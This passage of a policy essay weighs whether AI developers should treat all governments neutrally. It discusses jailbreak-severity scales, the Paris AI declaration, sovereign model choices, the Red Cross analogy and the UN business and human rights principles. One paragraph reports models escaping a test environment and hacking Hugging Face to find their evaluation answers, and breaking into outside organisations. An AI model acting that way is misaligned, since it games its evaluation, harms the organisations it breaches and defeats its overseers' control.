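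After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic asked for something like this, with rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". It also proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, with four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. A law could allow a ban only when a jailbreak scores above a set threshold. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak behind the June order would have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things. The company benefits from a scale that rates its own case as minor, so somebody else should set the threshold.

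Such a law would mostly protect access. A similar law on procurement could stop the Pentagon from punishing a developer for what its model refuses to do, and a law on surveillance could narrow demands for data. Foreign governments would have to trust the home state's courts and legislators, though they have no vote there. Most such laws contain an exception for emergencies, and a government in a crisis will want to use it.

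### Agreements between states

A treaty, unlike a domestic statute, can bind the home state to other governments. SWIFT, the bank messaging network, shows how this can work. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used secret subpoenas to get payment records from SWIFT's American data centre. The central banks of ten leading economies jointly oversaw SWIFT. The European Central Bank learned of the subpoenas in 2002 but considered itself bound to keep them secret. The public found out from *The New York Times* in 2006.

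SWIFT then opened a data centre in Switzerland to keep records of payments within Europe out of the United States. In 2010 the EU and the United States agreed that Europol, the EU's police agency, would check each American request before SWIFT supplied any data. The United States still gets a great deal of information, but under published rules and European checks. Europe could obtain these terms because it had data that the United States wanted. Oversight by several states failed when the overseers kept the secret, and improved after newspapers and the European Parliament took an interest.

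For AI, the nearest thing to an agreement is the declaration from the meeting President Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) begins with the aim of making AI "widely available to all". The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine countries, including France, Britain, Japan, Bahrain and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies the day after the meeting, so some signatures may have changed. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

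The signatories have agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a shared format, and warn each other of serious incidents. These steps would help a smaller country learn what a model can do, but they do not guarantee any country access to a model, or the same answers, data handling or military terms as other countries. The French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth. Without the United States among them, the signatories also have no say over the orders American developers must obey.

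One commitment in the text even works against foreign customers' interests. Developers promise to build ways of shutting down the models under their control. This is a sensible protection against misbehaving models, but a ministry in Helsinki might reasonably see it as the switch it was worried about in June. A more useful commitment is the governments' promise of confidential channels for employees who report "systemic risks". If an employee could safely report that a developer was favouring one state, a breach would be much harder to hide. However, it is uncertain whether favouritism counts as a systemic risk, and an engineer in San Francisco works under American law.

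### What governments choose now

Many governments use American services without waiting for a perfect safeguard, but they ask for more local control, and the companies have responded. Microsoft now processes AI requests from European customers within Europe, and it planned to offer domestic processing for its Copilot assistant in fifteen countries. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026, and Google works with Thales in France. Most of these offers protect customers' data better than their access to the services.

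Chinese open-weight models are the main alternative for governments that want to run a strong model themselves. In January 2025 India's technology minister said India would host DeepSeek's models on its own servers. Singapore's national AI programme used American models for earlier versions of its model for South-East Asian languages, but built the 2025 version on Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers at a state university in Abu Dhabi also built on Qwen, although the United Arab Emirates was the first partner in OpenAI's programme for governments. In early 2025 Australia, Taiwan and several South Korean ministries banned DeepSeek's app, which sends its users' questions to China, from official devices.

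European governments also buy from Mistral, which supplies the French armed forces but is only partly independent. *Microsoft's multibillion-dollar Mistral deal gives regulated industries European alternative to US-controlled AI* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Microsoft decided in July to put billions of dollars into Mistral's computing base in Europe. Eight European groups agreed in Paris in early December to work together to "win the AI race", according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026). Switzerland has moved furthest from commercial suppliers. Its public universities released a model called Apertus in September 2025 and published its weights, training data and methods, so outsiders can check how it was trained for national bias.

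| Choice | What it gives up in capability | What happens to updates |
|---|---|---|
| American model, hosted by the developer | Little, though the best cyber models go to selected partners | They arrive at once, but the US government can stop the whole service |
| American model, run by a local operator | New models and features may arrive late | They depend on the developer and on American export rules |
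| Chinese open weights on the government's own computers | A modest gap on many tasks, and the cost of computers and staff | The old file stays, but the developer may stop publishing new ones, and the user has to fix security problems |
| European supplier such as Mistral | A larger gap on the hardest tasks | They depend on a smaller company and on French and EU law |
| Publicly funded national model | The largest gap | They depend on the state's budget |

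The disadvantage of using a weaker model depends on the task. A tax office that drafts letters would hardly notice the gap between the best model and last year's, so it can choose the supplier it has least reason to fear. An agency that searches its country's power grid for security flaws wants the strongest model available, because attackers may have one. It faces the hardest choice, since the US government restricts the strongest models most closely.

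In *AI's biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency*, Haefner (2026) complains that too many executives choose a model without asking who ultimately controls it. Governments can reduce the risk of dependency by keeping a second model ready. If a ministry can move its work to an open-weight model within a week, losing access to the first model would mean a few days' delay and somewhat lower quality. Being able to switch easily also makes the developer's promise more believable, because the developer could lose the ministry as a customer if it broke the promise.

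## Should an AI developer try to be neutral?

The safeguards that make equal treatment believable cost money, and some would bring a developer into conflict with its own government. They are worth having only if neutrality is a good aim for an AI developer, and many people doubt that it is.

### The case for neutrality

Neutrality would help foreign users most, since American surveillance law protects them much less than it protects Americans. Eichensehr points out that technology companies could hardly make the same distinction, because most of their users live outside the United States and could stop using their products. Companies are also well placed to resist a government, because they know about secret demands that users never hear of, courts are more likely to let them sue, and they can afford good lawyers. Eichensehr compares this with James Madison's argument that Americans are safer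 under both state and federal governments because each checks the other.

A company can protect foreigners without being neutral. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* advises middle powers to sign data-centre contracts directly with companies like Nvidia and Anthropic. If Washington then tried to cut those countries off, the companies would lobby for exceptions to protect their investments. This relies only on the companies' self-interest. But it would do little for a country too poor to host a data centre worth defending, whereas a neutral company would owe Kenya the same defence as France.

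Neutrality might also help rival states to cooperate on safety. In July 2026, according to Uppsala University (2026), OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to their own evaluation. Anthropic then checked its past tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations. If a model escaped and threatened Chinese hospitals, Beijing might not believe a warning from a developer that it saw as an arm of the Pentagon. But governments can also build trust without neutrality by checking on each other, as American and Soviet inspectors did from 1988 when they visited each other's missile sites under a treaty.

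Another argument is that nobody chose these companies to take sides. In an encyclical presented in May 2026, Pope Leo XIV rejected the assumption that technical power automatically brings a right to govern. Fried reports that Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah accepted at the presentation that developers alone cannot set the ethical limits of their systems, because competition and money influence what they build. Eichensehr makes a similar point about Apple, which did not hold a vote among its users before refusing to help the FBI.

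But nobody voted for neutrality either, and refusing both sides favours the stronger one, as in the power grid example. In 2020 a UN working group on business and human rights wrote that businesses "are not neutral actors", because their operations influence a conflict even when they take no side. Companies' lack of a mandate is therefore a good reason to let others write their rules, but those rules need not be neutral.

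### What makes the Red Cross's neutrality work

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which helps victims of war, is the best-known example of neutrality in practice. Fiona Terry, who heads its research centre, once thought neutrality immoral and in 2000 urged the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières to drop it, arguing that it put oppressors and their victims on an equal footing. *Taking action, not sides* (Terry, 2022) explains how working for the ICRC in Myanmar and studying its work in Sudan and Afghanistan changed Terry's mind. The ICRC stays neutral so that each side will let it reach people in the territory that side controls. During the Rwandan genocide, the head of its team sat down with the killers at their roadblocks and spoke politely to them so that they would let an ambulance through.

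The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* gives a more recent example. In May 2025 the parties to the conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo asked the organisation to move 1,359 disarmed soldiers and their families from Goma to Kinshasa, a journey of nearly 2,000 kilometres that crossed an active front line. Neither side would have accepted an escort it thought was working for the other.

Several things make this possible. The ICRC does a narrow job that both sides want done, and it keeps away from military operations. States gave it that job in the Geneva Conventions, which every state has ratified. According to the ICRC's *Status update*, it has legal privileges in 106 states, including the United States and Russia. These typically protect its documents and data and spare its staff from testifying in court. Its home state, Switzerland, is also neutral, and recognised its international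 legal personality in the ICRC's *Agreement between the International Committee of the Red Cross* (1993). Only Swiss citizens sit in its governing assembly, a rule it defends as a sign of independence from the warring parties.

A frontier developer has almost none of this. It sells a product that armies want to use against each other, its home state fights wars, and courts can order it to hand over data. It also cannot copy the ICRC's practice of keeping most of what it learns confidential. Governments accept that practice partly because the ICRC has no product to sell them, but if a developer kept its dealings with governments equally private, foreign customers would have no way to check its promises.

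A developer might still be neutral in a small part of its work. For example, it could warn hospitals and water companies in every country about software flaws its models find. Warring states might accept this, as they accept ambulances, though the developer's home state would have to allow it.

Even the ICRC's neutrality has limits, which it learned from its worst failure, its silence about the Holocaust. Its leaders defended that silence partly on grounds of neutrality. In *Remembering the Shoah*, Maurer (2015), speaking as the organisation's president, said that it had treated Nazi Germany as a "regular partner" that occasionally broke the law, and had "lost its moral compass". Under its present policy the ICRC may stop its activities, withdraw from a country or, as a last resort, denounce abuses publicly.

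### Equal treatment as complicity

Eichensehr takes a similar warning from Switzerland itself. After the war, an independent commission set up by the Swiss government found that Swiss banks had carried on business as usual with German ones, which gave Germany foreign currency to buy essential goods for its war economy. Defenders of Switzerland's purchases of German gold said that neutrality had required them. The commission found that neutrality had only permitted the purchases, so the Swiss were responsible for choosing to make them. Eichensehr fears that technology companies will use neutrality as the same kind of excuse.

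An AI developer could easily treat two governments equally and still affect their citizens very differently, for example by selling the same tool for analysing private messages to Norway and to a state that jails its critics.

The best reply is that cutting off a whole country also hurts people there. When China demanded censorship, some American companies stayed and argued that a limited service was better for users than none. Eichensehr cites evidence that liberal Chinese bloggers tended to agree, but thinks this defence could be either a reasonable judgement or a convenient rationalisation. A developer can avoid part of this dilemma by refusing particular uses instead of whole countries. It could refuse to analyse private messages for either government and still help both run their hospitals.

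### Should developers help democracies to lead?

Dario Amodei wants democracies to keep the lead by denying chips to their rivals, while Sam Altman wants to spread American AI to more countries. Both think that whoever leads in AI will gain great power, and that this power is safer with governments whose citizens can remove them. If they are right, a developer that helps every government equally gives away an advantage for democracies that may be hard to recover.

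*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes an academic version of this argument, favoring governments over companies. It compares three possible builders of advanced AI: large technology companies, a national government, and a group of allies led by the United States. It argues that companies are less secure than states and face strong incentives to race. A project run by several democratically accountable governments would raise fewer concerns about legitimacy, though it would be less secure than a national one. The paper says experts have not agreed on the best choice. It also warns that other states might respond by racing, cutting corners on safety or threatening conflict.

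Companies also have selfish reasons to talk about rivalry with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how they have used it to ask for lighter regulation. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for Senate testimony in 2018 called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese ones. A self-serving argument can still be correct, but a government such as Indonesia's has reason to be suspicious of it.

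The bigger problem is that loyalty to democracies doesn't settle what a developer should do when a democracy asks for something abusive. The limits Amodei wants on such abuses depend on what a government does with the model, so even a developer that takes sides needs a rule about how governments behave.

### Should elected governments decide instead?

The Pentagon argues that suppliers should not set such limits at all. Fried presents its case in three steps. First, terms such as "weapon" and "human in the loop" are vague, and democracies leave it to legislatures, courts and military authorities to interpret them. Second, if every supplier sets its own restrictions, an operation during a crisis could comply with one company's policy and break another's. Third, a supplier that can suspend a critical system has something close to a veto over the state. Froman adds the constitutional point that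 citizens have given the state, and no company, a monopoly on violence.

Altman has come close to accepting this. In March 2026, after the strikes on Iran, he told employees who might object to particular military operations, "You don't get to weigh in on that." Techdirt's *Anthropic stories* quotes the remark from a partial transcript that CNBC reviewed.

The Pentagon's case supports legislation more strongly than it supports obeying the Pentagon. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) observes that officials and companies are settling the most important limits on military AI in contract negotiations, while legislatures have passed few binding rules. Congress could forbid a use or require suppliers to support it, and such a law would have democratic authority that the defence secretary's preferred contract terms lack. Froman also asks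 whether citizens can remain sovereign over a government that uses such models without limits.

Calling a refusal a veto is also an exaggeration while the government can buy elsewhere, as it did when Anthropic refused. A refusal would come closer to a veto if every leading developer refused the same uses. The Pentagon's second and third complaints are therefore hard to satisfy together, because a common policy would end the confusion between suppliers but make their refusal much harder to get around.

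The argument from elections also applies only weakly to people abroad. American voters can authorise their government to act for them, but Yemenis and Canadians have no part in that choice. If every developer simply obeyed its home government, foreign customers would have to treat AI companies as they treat national arms makers.

### One published standard for every government

A developer could instead approve some uses and refuse others, applying one published standard to every government, including its own. The best existing candidate is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under Principle 11, companies should avoid infringing human rights wherever they operate, even where national law requires less. The rights are those in the main international agreements, and in war companies should also respect international humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight. Under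 Principle 17, companies should look for possible harms before they occur and keep checking for them.

Suppose the interior ministry of a democracy asks a developer to combine every resident's phone location, purchases and messages, and to list people who might join violent protests. Parliament has passed a law that allows this. Under the UN principles, the law does not settle whether the developer should help, because international agreements protect people from arbitrary interference with their privacy. The developer's model would do the analysis, so the developer would be contributing to the harm and should refuse. It could offer to help with named suspects under a judge's warrant. It should also refuse to help the ministry watch a neighbouring country's population, a case that Anthropic's exception for Americans did not cover.

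Suppose an autocratic government wants to forecast floods on a river where two million people live. The forecasts could save many lives, so the developer should probably help, but it should first look for ways they could do harm. The government might fail to warn a persecuted minority, or use the phone data it collected for flood alerts to track its opponents. In a war, its army might use the forecasts to plan a river crossing. The developer could require the government to publish the forecasts and refuse to handle phone data. If abuses appeared later, under Principle 19 it should first use its influence and, before leaving, weigh the harm to people who would lose the warnings.

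The other positions give different answers:

| Position | Mass surveillance for a democracy | Flood forecasts for an autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-participation** | Allowed if it is not part of a conflict | Allowed if they are not part of a conflict |
| **Equal treatment** | Depends on the company's rule, which must be the same for all | Depends on the same rule |
| **Helping democracies lead** | Allowed unless a separate rule forbids abuse | Doubtful if they would strengthen a rival |
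| **Obeying the home government** | Allowed if the home government approves | Allowed if the home government approves |
| **UN Guiding Principles** | Refused | Allowed with conditions |

In practice, this would mean applying the same test to every government and judging each by what it wants to do. Some governments would receive less help than others because they would make many more requests that failed the test.

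The standard is less useful in war. Humanitarian law binds both sides in the same way, whoever started the fighting. A developer that relied on that law alone could help an invader and its victim on the same terms, as long as both fought lawfully. To favour the victim, the developer would need another rule, perhaps based on the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. The UN principles also give little guidance on ordinary spying between governments.

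### Who writes the standard, and who applies it at home?

A company that wrote its own standard would face the objection that nobody elected it. The UN principles avoid much of this objection. According to Privacy International's *United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously on 16 June 2011. The United States, China and Russia were all members of the council at the time, so none of them can easily call the principles a rival's invention.

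Somebody still has to interpret the principles, which do not define mass surveillance, so the Pentagon's complaint about vague terms applies here too. The principles advise companies to consult outside experts and the people affected, and to report publicly where the risk of severe harm is high. A developer could give hard cases to a panel from several countries and publish its reasons. But if the company appoints and pays the panel, foreign governments will doubt the panel's independence, especially when the request comes from Washington.

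A developer can apply the standard more easily to its home state's contracts than to its home state's orders. Companies can turn down business, as Anthropic did when it kept its two restrictions, though the D.C. Circuit's ruling shows that they may lose defence contracts as a result. Principle 23 allows for cases where companies may be unable to meet the standard in full because the law compels them. In those cases, they should obey applicable law, respect human rights as far as they can and be able to demonstrate their efforts. A company under a gag order cannot demonstrate those efforts publicly.

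Criminal law might in theory give executives a reason to resist an abusive order. According to the commentary on the principles, most international case law treats someone as aiding a crime if they knowingly give practical help that has a substantial effect on it. But the United States does not belong to the International Criminal Court and has imposed sanctions on it, so an American executive has much more to fear from disobeying the US government than from being prosecuted by the court.
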